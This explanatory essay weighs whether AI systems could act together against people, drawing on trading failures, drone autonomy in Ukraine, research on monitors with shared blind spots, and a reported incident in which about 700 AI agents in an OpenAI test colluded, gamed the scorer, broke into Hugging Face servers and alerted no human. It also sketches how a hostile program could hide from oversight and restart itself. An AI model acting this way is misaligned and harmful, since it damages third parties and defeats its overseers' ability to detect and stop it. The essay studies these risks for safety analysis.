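In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. Together, these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's limit. Knight lost over $460 million. Outside investors rescued it within days with $400 million, and a rival bought the firm the following year.

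The system behind these orders normally accounted for only about 1% of US share trading. But during the failure it made up more than half of the trading in 37 stocks, and their prices moved by more than 10%. Even a faulty program that does nothing to hide can be hard to switch off. Knight's engineers had full access to their own servers, but they made the problem worse because they had misdiagnosed it.

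### The rules that help people recover

| Safeguard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the market | The whole market stops if the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day; the Limit Up-Limit Down plan pauses single shares | Article 48 of the MiFID II directive requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading |
| Cancelling trades | Exchange rules on "clearly erroneous" trades | Article 48 also requires exchanges to be able to cancel or correct trades in exceptional cases |
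| Blocking bad orders | SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to check orders against error and capital limits | Article 17 of MiFID II requires trading firms to have limits and controls |
| Stopping one firm's programs | Rule 15c3-5 requires controls that block orders, but does not name a stop function | Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to be able to cancel all their open orders at once |

Regulators wrote several of these rules in response to the failures, though the five-second pause in 2010 came from the futures exchange's own rule. In May 2010, the US market-wide halt did not apply to a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m., so it would not have stopped trading even if the fall had been slightly larger. The 7% limit replaced it in 2013 and triggered four market-wide halts in March 2020.

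Knight lost money even though Rule 15c3-5 already required the controls the firm lacked. Its chief executive had signed a faulty certificate of compliance without noticing the fault. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of its losses.

The fastest of these safeguards are programs, since no person could have noticed the E-Mini's fall and stopped it within a second. People chose the program's rule in advance and had the authority to overrule the result afterwards. That authority depended on decisions that people had not delegated. Exchange officials decided which trades to cancel, investors decided whether to rescue a firm, and regulators and judges assigned the blame. They had time to act because US share trades then took three business days to settle, and clearing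 houses stood between buyers and sellers until the money and shares changed hands.

### AI agents as traders

In 2026 several American brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Public began in March, Robinhood in May, and SoFi and Coinbase in June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. Public requires the customer to approve an agent before it starts, and Coinbase relies on customer-set limits on trade size and spending. Robinhood notifies customers of every trade but states that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents. In June, seven Democratic members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions and warned that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades.

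Their concern resembles the events of August 2007, and researchers have begun to test it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's response that moved the price toward the asset's true value, and measured whether the remainders were similar. If these remainders have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over *N* traders is

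ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding traders shrinks the second term but not the first. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of nearly one half. By the formula, ten such traders would have a variance of about 0.011, and a thousand would still have 0.010. If their errors were independent, a thousand would have a variance of about 0.00002.

More capable models were more similar to each other, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. That would weaken the protection people get from using several suppliers. But the 21 pairs in the analysis come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations, and the reported statistics overstate the strength of the evidence.

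Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which models from one family replaced between 0% and 100% of traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as the models' share rose. When every model received commentary claiming that the true value was 25–30% below the displayed figure, the price strayed further from the true value as their share rose. At a share of 100%, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. So the same level of delegation improved or worsened pricing depending on whether the agents shared a mistake. The experiment was harsh because the commentary told the agents to trade on the false estimate and no better-informed traders could profit from correcting them.

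*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven leading models in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding. Each depositor in a bank run does best by withdrawing if enough others do, and an officer deciding whether to join a coup faces a similar choice. All the models failed in some cases, and the outcome depended on getting enough agents to commit before the panic became self-reinforcing. The same safeguard helped some models much more than others, so a bank that changed its model could lose a protection that had worked in testing.

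Changing the model might not remove a shared weakness either. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues that agents that represent market data in the same way miss the same signals. In its simulations, these blind spots carry over to each new model if the industry standardises on it quickly enough. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes crashes from simultaneous selling by such agents as plausible.

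### Monitors that share a blind spot

Other AI systems could monitor the traders, but this may help less than it appears to, as the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The formula for correlated traders also applies to monitors' errors. If the correlation between monitors is one half, five together have 60% of the error variance of one, and a hundred still have just over 50%. In their trading example, all the monitors read the same market data feed, so someone who falsified the feed would mislead them all. Monitors that run on the same model would also share its mistakes.

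Such monitors would detect a problem, though slowly. Adding monitors doesn't help when none of them tracks what has changed. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a coding agent whose monitors count its destructive operations without recording their targets. The agent could switch from deleting drafts to deleting the live product without changing the count.

A monitor also has to check often enough to catch a problem in time. In another of their examples, a trading agent drifts toward its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second needs about 3.5 seconds to be confident that something is wrong. By the same formula, one that checked every 30 seconds would need more than 17 minutes. These parameters are illustrative, but Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits.

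Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no monitor helps against an action that takes effect instantly and cannot be undone, and that only removing the agent's ability to act does. This follows almost directly from their assumption that monitoring has no effect on how often such an action occurs. Their conclusion still explains why trading firms apply hard limits to orders before they reach the exchange. A compulsory delay also helps, because it gives people time to interrupt the action.

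### Why people could reverse these failures

The three failures show that a high share of automated trading did not by itself make a failure irreversible. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if most of the programs turned hostile, because the share that failed together was never close to 100%. Knight's failure involved one firm's servers, and the 2007 losses involved one kind of fund. In 2010 many programs stopped trading, which was harmful, but people were still free to restart them.

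None of the programs tried to prevent recovery. Knight's servers kept emailing error messages, and nothing stopped its staff from disconnecting the servers. A hostile program with the same access could have suppressed the emails, kept each order small enough to look normal, and restarted itself elsewhere. It could also have timed its trades so that the exchanges had no obvious errors to cancel.

Recovery would be harder still if AI took over the functions that people used to repair the damage in 2010 and 2012. Exchanges might use AI to decide which trades to cancel, and clearing houses might use it to decide which firms must pay in more money. Faster settlement also leaves less time to intervene. American share trades now settle in one business day instead of three, and blockchain transfers are often final within minutes, usually with no official able to cancel them. People could lose most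 of their means of recovery even if the automated share of trading stayed at 60–73%.

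## Autonomy in military forces since the war in Ukraine

People could repair the trading failures partly because no program could keep them away from its servers by force, which armed machines could do. Ukraine and Russia each plan to build about seven million drones in 2026, and Ukrainian officials say that drones cause most Russian casualties. These figures show how far drones have replaced shells, but they are a poor guide to how much force AI controls, because a person still steers most of the drones or at least picks their targets.

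### From steering a drone to choosing its target

The most common drone in the war is the first-person-view drone (FPV), a small aircraft that carries explosives and sends live video to its pilot. Under *remote piloting*, the pilot steers it all the way to the target. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone usually crashes.

Under *terminal guidance*, the pilot flies the drone close to the target and marks it on a screen, and software steers the rest of the way, usually the last 100 to 1,000 metres (Breaking Defense, 2025). VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack on a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones. The third crew, flying a model called Bumblebee, checked its picture of the warehouse against a digital map, locked on and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost contact with the crew as it dived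 but still hit the wall.

Under *target selection*, the machine finds a target, decides to strike it and attacks, whereas terminal guidance delegates only the steering. The US military calls a weapon autonomous only if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any unmanned machine.

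A high percentage of automation can obscure who decides to attack. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system for shooting down Russia's long-range Shahed drones that automates 95% of an interception. The operator still selects the target and orders the strike, according to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*.

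The best evidence that weapons have selected their own targets in the war concerns the V2U, a Russian drone. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found computers able to run recognition software but no equipment that would let an operator control the drones. In combat, the drones appeared to pick their own targets and use painted markings to stay in groups. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon and that it keeps using the V2U although the drone has hurt civilians. The conclusion about autonomy depends on Ukrainian analysis of an enemy weapon.

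A narrower form of target selection is much older. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that some air defences have had an automatic mode since at least the 1980s. Once a ship's crew switches it on, the system can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Armies have seldom used these modes in war, and in 2003 Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft.

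### How many drones the two sides build

Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The figures for Ukraine from 2023 onwards come from a deputy defence minister quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The figures for Russia come from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026).

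| Year | Ukraine, all military drones | Russia, FPV drones only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 | No figure |
| 2023 | 800,000 | No figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | No figure |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 4 million |
| 2026 (planned) | 7 million | Over 7 million |

Both officials had reasons to give high numbers, since Ukraine wants investment in its factories and wants allies to take Russian production seriously. Fewer drones also reach the troops than the output figures suggest. Ukraine's forces expected to receive three million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025).

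Some widely quoted figures are for capacity, meaning how many drones factories could make if someone paid for them. In a June 2025 speech asking for investment, President Zelensky said Ukraine could make eight million drones a year (Rozouvan, *Ukraine can manufacture eight million unmanned systems annually, says Zelensky*). By July 2026 the claim had grown to ten million (TechRadar, *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*).

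Russia also fires long-range drones at cities, ports and power stations. In autumn 2026 it launched 10,946 propeller-driven drones, including decoys, and 9,458 jet-powered ones, according to LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026). Ukraine shot down about 80% of the propeller-driven drones and 60–70% of the jet-powered ones, so between 5,000 and 6,000, including some decoys, got past its defences.

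### The share of casualties

Estimates of the damage that drones do range from 60% to 95%, and they measure different things.

| Date | Share | Share of what | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | About 70% | Russian losses | Earlier estimates that Business Insider cited |
| January 2026 | At least 80% | Successful Ukrainian strikes | President Zelensky |
| January 2026 | 60% | Russian losses, from FPVs alone | National Security and Defense Council |
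| February 2026 | About 60% | All damage by fire at the front | Oleksandr Syrskyi, commander-in-chief |
| June 2026 | Over 90% | Hits on the enemy | Fedorov, as defence minister |
| July 2026 | About 95% | Russian losses along the front | Fedorov, after leaving office |

Zimo's *Ukrajina se gotovo ekskluzivno prebacila na dronove* gives the first two figures, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine published its own in *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). According to UNIAN's *Не артилерія*, Syrskyi attributed the other 40% to the artillery, which he also commands.

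Fedorov's figures are the highest. He repeated the 95% figure in September while calling for an "Army of Robots", according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. He also ran a scheme that gives units points for each confirmed hit, which they exchange for more drones and other equipment. Drone crews therefore have a strong reason to record every hit, and their cameras make that easy, whereas a gun crew may never see where its shell lands. Fedorov's total also includes hits on other drones, according to Censor.NET's *Since start of year, Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy* (2026), so it can rise without any change in what kills soldiers.

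None of the six figures separates remotely piloted drones from those that steered themselves, so all six could be correct even if every drone in Ukraine had a human pilot.

### How many drones guide themselves

The only count of drones with automatic guidance is for 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, according to CSIS. Ukraine built nearly two million drones that year, so the share was about 0.5%. Breaking Defense notes that the count includes only drones that definitely had AI guidance, so the true number may have been much higher.

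Kyiv planned to put AI guidance in roughly half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, though it is unclear whether it did. The Kyiv Independent calls terminal guidance "fairly standard" on FPV drones and says that one company sells the module for about $70. But VTC News reported in January 2026 that drones flown entirely by people were still numerous and caused most of the casualties. In April Fedorov described machine vision on every front-line drone as the final goal, according to 24 Kanal's *Федоров розкрив, як ШІ вже воює на фронті*, so some drones must still have lacked it. These reports are consistent with AI guidance on anywhere from a few per cent to more than half of drones.

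Automatic guidance is rarer in air defence. Ukrainian interceptors made only "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026, according to a New York Times report that JL (2026) reposted. By comparison, Russia launches thousands of long-range drones a month.

Most drones that guide themselves pursue a target that a person chose. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, drawing on a Business Insider interview, reports that Ukraine does not use fully automated weapons. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described what exists as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and locking on to a target.

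### Ground robots and the people behind the machines

Fedorov said in UNIAN's *У Мінцифри розповіли, коли ЗСУ почнуть застосовувати "рій дронів" на фронті* that Ukraine bought several thousand ground robots in 2024 and expected to need tens of thousands in 2025. Its robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. That is about 245 missions a day, so as few as 245 robots could have carried them out if each did one a day.

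Unmanned attacks can still need many people. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of armed ground robots and first-person-view (FPV) drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people operated all the robots remotely.

FPV drones also usually need several people each in combat. A strike team typically has three to six members, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and guards, according to Resilience Media. In April 2026 Fedorov announced that Ukrainian pilots had shot down targets from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away, according to Info.sk's *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne* (2026). Working from that distance makes pilots safer but does not reduce their number.

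Russia's plans offer a rough check on whether the ratio is changing. Its separate drone force had 80,000 soldiers in January 2026 and was due to grow to more than 165,000 during the year, according to Verkkouutiset's *Rintaman huoltoa suojataan massiivisilla verkkojen tunneleilla* (2026). Dividing FPV output by these numbers gives about 50 drones a year per soldier before the expansion and about 42 after it. These figures are imprecise because many of these soldiers do not fly drones and other units also use FPVs. But an army that expected AI to replace its pilots soon would have less reason to double its drone force.

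### The United States and China

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It received about $500 million in the 2024 budget, and the Pentagon requested a similar amount for 2025. According to news reports, hundreds of systems had been delivered by the deadline. Not all of them were autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's definition. With the Switchblade 600 attack drone, for example, an operator decides whether to strike. A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, took over the work.

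A later American programme, Drone Dominance, has a budget of $1.1 billion and will have ordered just under 200,000 drones by February 2027, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*. The official in charge expected Ukraine to make about 500,000 FPV drones a month in 2026, and at that rate the American order equals about 12 days of Ukrainian production. Most of the money buys small attack drones, but we cannot tell from the total how many will have automatic guidance.

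China publishes no comparable figures. Its military parade in September 2025 included unmanned aircraft, vehicles and submarines, but a parade cannot show what they do without an operator. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported a test in which one soldier controlled a swarm of more than 200 drones. If the report is accurate, China has done in a test what neither Russia nor Ukraine does routinely in the war.

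### How much force AI could direct today

Zelensky's figure implies that drones carry out 80% of Ukraine's successful strikes. As a guess, suppose that software steers the last stretch in half of those drone strikes and chooses the target in one in a hundred. Drones that finish the attack by themselves would then account for 40% of all successful strikes, and drones that choose their own targets for 0.8%. Even if ten times as many drones chose their own targets, AI would choose the target in only 8% of successful strikes.

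Strikes at the front are also only part of a country's coercive capacity, which includes infantry, police, crewed ships and aircraft, and nuclear weapons. Ukraine's drone branch has about 2.5% of the country's military personnel and makes 35% of the hits, according to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*. The rest of the military still holds trenches, mans checkpoints and guards bridges. Most countries have far fewer attack drones than Ukraine.

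Weapons that let AI choose and attack targets without a person probably make up well under 1% of the world's coercive capacity, excluding air defences in automatic modes. This estimate is based on how few such weapons have been reported, and armies keep some weapons secret. If it is right, AI defectors would hold less than 1% of that capacity even if they controlled every such weapon, far below the 20–40% hostile share that the earlier invented examples assumed people could overcome.

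Defecting AIs might also seize weapons that people had not delegated to them. A remotely piloted drone follows commands from whatever controls its link, so hostile software in a control station could replace the pilot. The software would get little use from the drones, though, because someone has to charge, arm and launch each FPV, which flies once and explodes. The crews would notice within minutes that they no longer controlled their drones, and could refuse to launch any more.

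The software on the drones is also unlikely to start a defection. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips. A program that recognises a tank and steers towards it can't plan a defection. A defection would have to come from a more capable system with access to many drones, such as one that updates their software or assigns their targets.

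### Software that proposes targets

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported, citing six intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds approving a target, mostly to check that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 in a little over 200 hours. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers are right, the software made most of the decisions even though a person approved every strike.

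The US military uses Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other data and suggests targets. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an army corps using it could match, with about 20 people, the targeting work that 2,000 people did in the Iraq war. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion.

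*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a wider American project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services and allied forces, in which AI would sort incoming information for commanders. The US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon find a way to measure the project's progress.

Ukraine's equivalent is Delta, a digital map that combines reports from drones and sensors. A pilot can mark a target on it, and any unit in range can attack without waiting for orders. Robert Brovdi, who commands the drone branch, estimates that he delegates about 90% of combat decisions to his soldiers, according to Fakti.bg, citing the *WSJ*. Those decisions depend on the map, so an AI system that placed false marks on Delta could send human pilots to attack the wrong places. Pilots see the target on video and might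 notice that something was wrong, but this check is weaker when the target is a building that looks the same whoever is inside.

AI already does much of the work that feeds such systems. According to CSIS, it replaces 99% of human labour in analysing recorded sound and intercepted messages. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry is testing SPECTR, which predicts what Russian forces may do and drafts options for commanders. *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks from past data* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a program that forecasts the type, area and time of Russian drone attacks, and another, still in trials, that ranks plans for artillery fire.

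Russia has similar plans. In December 2025 the head of its drone forces described a single digital system that would combine reconnaissance, target allocation, strike control and jamming, according to LB.ua. A Ukrainian air force colonel told reporters that Russia already seems to use AI to plan its raids. Adevărul notes that this is his own assessment and that nobody has confirmed it independently.

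An army could therefore depend on AI to know where the enemy is even if it gave AI no control of weapons. If a system that chose which targets commanders saw were to defect, it could misdirect them much as a system that transmitted a general staff's orders could.

### Communications and supply

In February 2026 Starlink, the American satellite internet service, cut off Russian forces in Ukraine that had obtained access indirectly. The loss made their operations harder, according to Expansión's *Ucrania convierte los drones en una industria que redefine su guerra* (2026). Ukraine also depends on Starlink, for example to control its Hornet attack drones. The company that runs the network could therefore hamper either army by cutting off its access, and so could an AI system that controlled the network.

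People also need the link to stop a drone. The operator of a Hornet can call off an attack while the satellite connection lasts, but nobody can recall a V2U that has no radio. Jamming and network shutdowns will work less well against drones as they come to depend less on a link. A hostile AI also could not redirect a drone in flight without a link, so it would have to change the software before launch, when the people who maintain the drones have a chance to inspect it.

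Supplies limit drone forces as much as communication links do. At seven million drones a year, Ukraine would use about 19,000 a day, so a force cut off from its factories would soon run out. CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* estimates that the share of Ukrainian drones that depend on Chinese components fell from nearly all in the first year of the war to around 38% in 2025. That makes Ukraine less vulnerable if China cuts off components, but it also means that withholding them would be a less effective way for outsiders to stop a force that had fallen into the wrong hands.

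Drones can also cut off supplies to the people they attack. Fewer than 10 ships used the ports around Odesa in September 2026, down from about 400 in July, according to LB.ua. Russian attacks on shipping had made the route too dangerous. Hostile machines that did the same to a country's ports would leave its people less time to recover.

### What pushes armies towards autonomy

Jamming is the most direct reason for adding autonomy to drones. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises a first-person-view (FPV) drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. If an ordinary drone costs $500 (an invented but plausible price) and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. With a $70 module and a 75% hit rate, each hit costs $760. The hit rates come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who sell the modules. According to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled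 war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, the report's author used to advise Ukraine's government.

A shortage of soldiers also encourages autonomy. Ukraine's leaders see drones as a way to make up for having fewer troops and less artillery than Russia, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a self-guiding drone in 30 minutes to a day, whereas learning to pilot an ordinary drone took many hours of flying.

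Competition may matter even more in the long run. Scharre told Rodriguez that fighting could become too fast for people to follow. He compared this to high-frequency trading, but pointed out that war has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt trading. He quoted Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions. An army that kept people in charge might then have to choose between copying its enemy and losing.

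### What holds them back

Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, instead of relying on terminal guidance. These made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact. If other units follow the National Guard, heavier jamming could lead to more remote piloting rather than less.

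Target recognition also remains unreliable. Rob Lee, a military analyst, said in December 2026 that Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia but that their recognition software still made a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might go wrong and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He doubted that operators would disappear even in the medium term. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, told the International Policy Digest that early forms of autonomy adapt poorly to rapidly changing conditions.

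*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. A later experiment with 12 newer models gave similar results, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Although these were simulations, they give commanders a good reason not to hand decisions over to language models.

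Scharre said that senior American officers want people to remain in control, although official US policy does not require it. He estimated that AI makes up about 1% of the Pentagon's budget and expected the move to machine-speed warfare to take decades. He thought armies tend to be conservative until a war shows them what works. Ukraine and Russia are in such a war, so they may move faster than he expects the United States to.

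Forecasts from people who promote the technology have been too optimistic. In December 2024 Fedorov thought that the first real use of drone swarms might come in 2025. In October 2025 Scharre said that the drones in Ukraine were still mostly remote-controlled and weren't cooperating in any way, though the V2U's painted markings suggest that a simple form of cooperation had begun. Fedorov now expects drones that attack targets on their own, and then battles between AI-controlled drones.

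## Observed evidence on whether many AI agents would act together

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents on OpenAI's computers found a way to exchange messages during a security test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They cooperated far more than drones in Ukraine, which have barely begun to cooperate with one another. Crawley and Tanaka built their growth model on this incident, which is also a rare chance to observe the joint share that the threshold depends on.

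### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

Many of the agents' tasks were accidentally impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them asked for help in a software service that all the agents used. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there, and by 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying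 the agents' messages and written reasoning.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. So hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer, and some looked for information about it on Hugging Face. On 11 July one agent extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined the attack within hours. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

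OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. Hundreds of agents had acted on one false belief, which came from a single document and was passed on to new agents.

### What share of the agents took part

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the joint share depends on which of them one counts.

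| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least tens of thousands | 3.5% if there were 20,000, less if there were more |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The 90% figure is for agents that knew about the attack and had already been working with the attackers. It would be the relevant figure for a defection that nearly every system heard about and could join. The 3.5% figure is a better guide if most systems never learn that a defection is under way.

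Few agents found the board because few looked for help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the 898 tasks in the test. Copies of the same model therefore behaved differently depending on the task they were given.

Whether an agent joined the attack may also have depended on its model. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. But Sol produced about 10% of the transcripts that the investigators collected from the board's users (122 of 1,196). If 5% of the 700 attackers were Sol, about 35 of its 122 agents joined (29%), compared with about 62% of the research model's agents. This comparison is rough because the 5%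 figure in Greenblatt (2026), a summary that Redwood published under the same title, is Sol's share of the activity, not of the agents.

### Why they joined

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining shared equipment or passwords. These counts overlap because an agent could have several motives. An AI classifier produced them, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary motive.

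Neither account suggests that the agents wanted power over people. Their readiness to help one another is more relevant to a joint defection. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, whereas each member of a human conspiracy has a reason to let somebody else take the risks. But the agents that made sacrifices often had little to lose, because many of the agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

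Other agents' participation also served as a reason to join. One agent accepted that the attack was outside its assignment, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Among agents on the board, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after the first successful data extraction. This increase resembles the cascade in Granovetter's riot model and fits Christiano's idea that early success draws in others. It does not show whether the agents were responding to the number of attackers or to the news that the attack worked.

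Some agents were also following orders. A quarter of the 100 joiners had received an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. OpenAI describes another case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

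### Refusals, and the absence of warnings

At least one agent refused to take part after recognising that others were uploading malicious files. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to private data, and obeyed when a fourth vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts like these rarely changed what the agents did.

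None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. They reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. This is a problem for Ngo's argument that AI systems would police one another. The agents did enforce rules about who could change shared files and when to wait, but these rules protected the group's project.

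The result might have been different if OpenAI had given the agents an obvious way to report misconduct. The agents were cheating too, so reporting others could have lost them their own scores. An AI system that was doing its job properly when others defected would have less to lose by warning people.

### How people ended it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using an earlier message board. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service they were using, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased their messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and new agents were exchanging messages again within a day, since clearing the board had not changed the model's tendency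 to create one.

The attack on Hugging Face weakened before anyone at OpenAI intervened. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

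An alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and later quarantined the research model. Eleven days had passed since the agents created the main message board. Once people understood what was happening, they could stop it by ending the runs, because the agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled. The delay was in recognising the danger, which is the first of Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for a successful shutdown.

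### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share its flaws, but a defection across the economy would involve models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time.

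Models with the same developer or design made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). Ross and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trading models.

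Two models that make the same factual error would not necessarily turn against their operators together, because a wrong answer on a test harms no one and requires no cooperation. Experiments on cooperation are more relevant, and they show larger differences between models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of copies of the same model played a game in which one player can give resources to another, who receives double the amount. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned significantly more through cooperation than copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn earned more than copies of GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and the game involved nothing forbidden.

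Similar errors also make it harder to use one AI to watch another. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code. They saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but could not rule it out.

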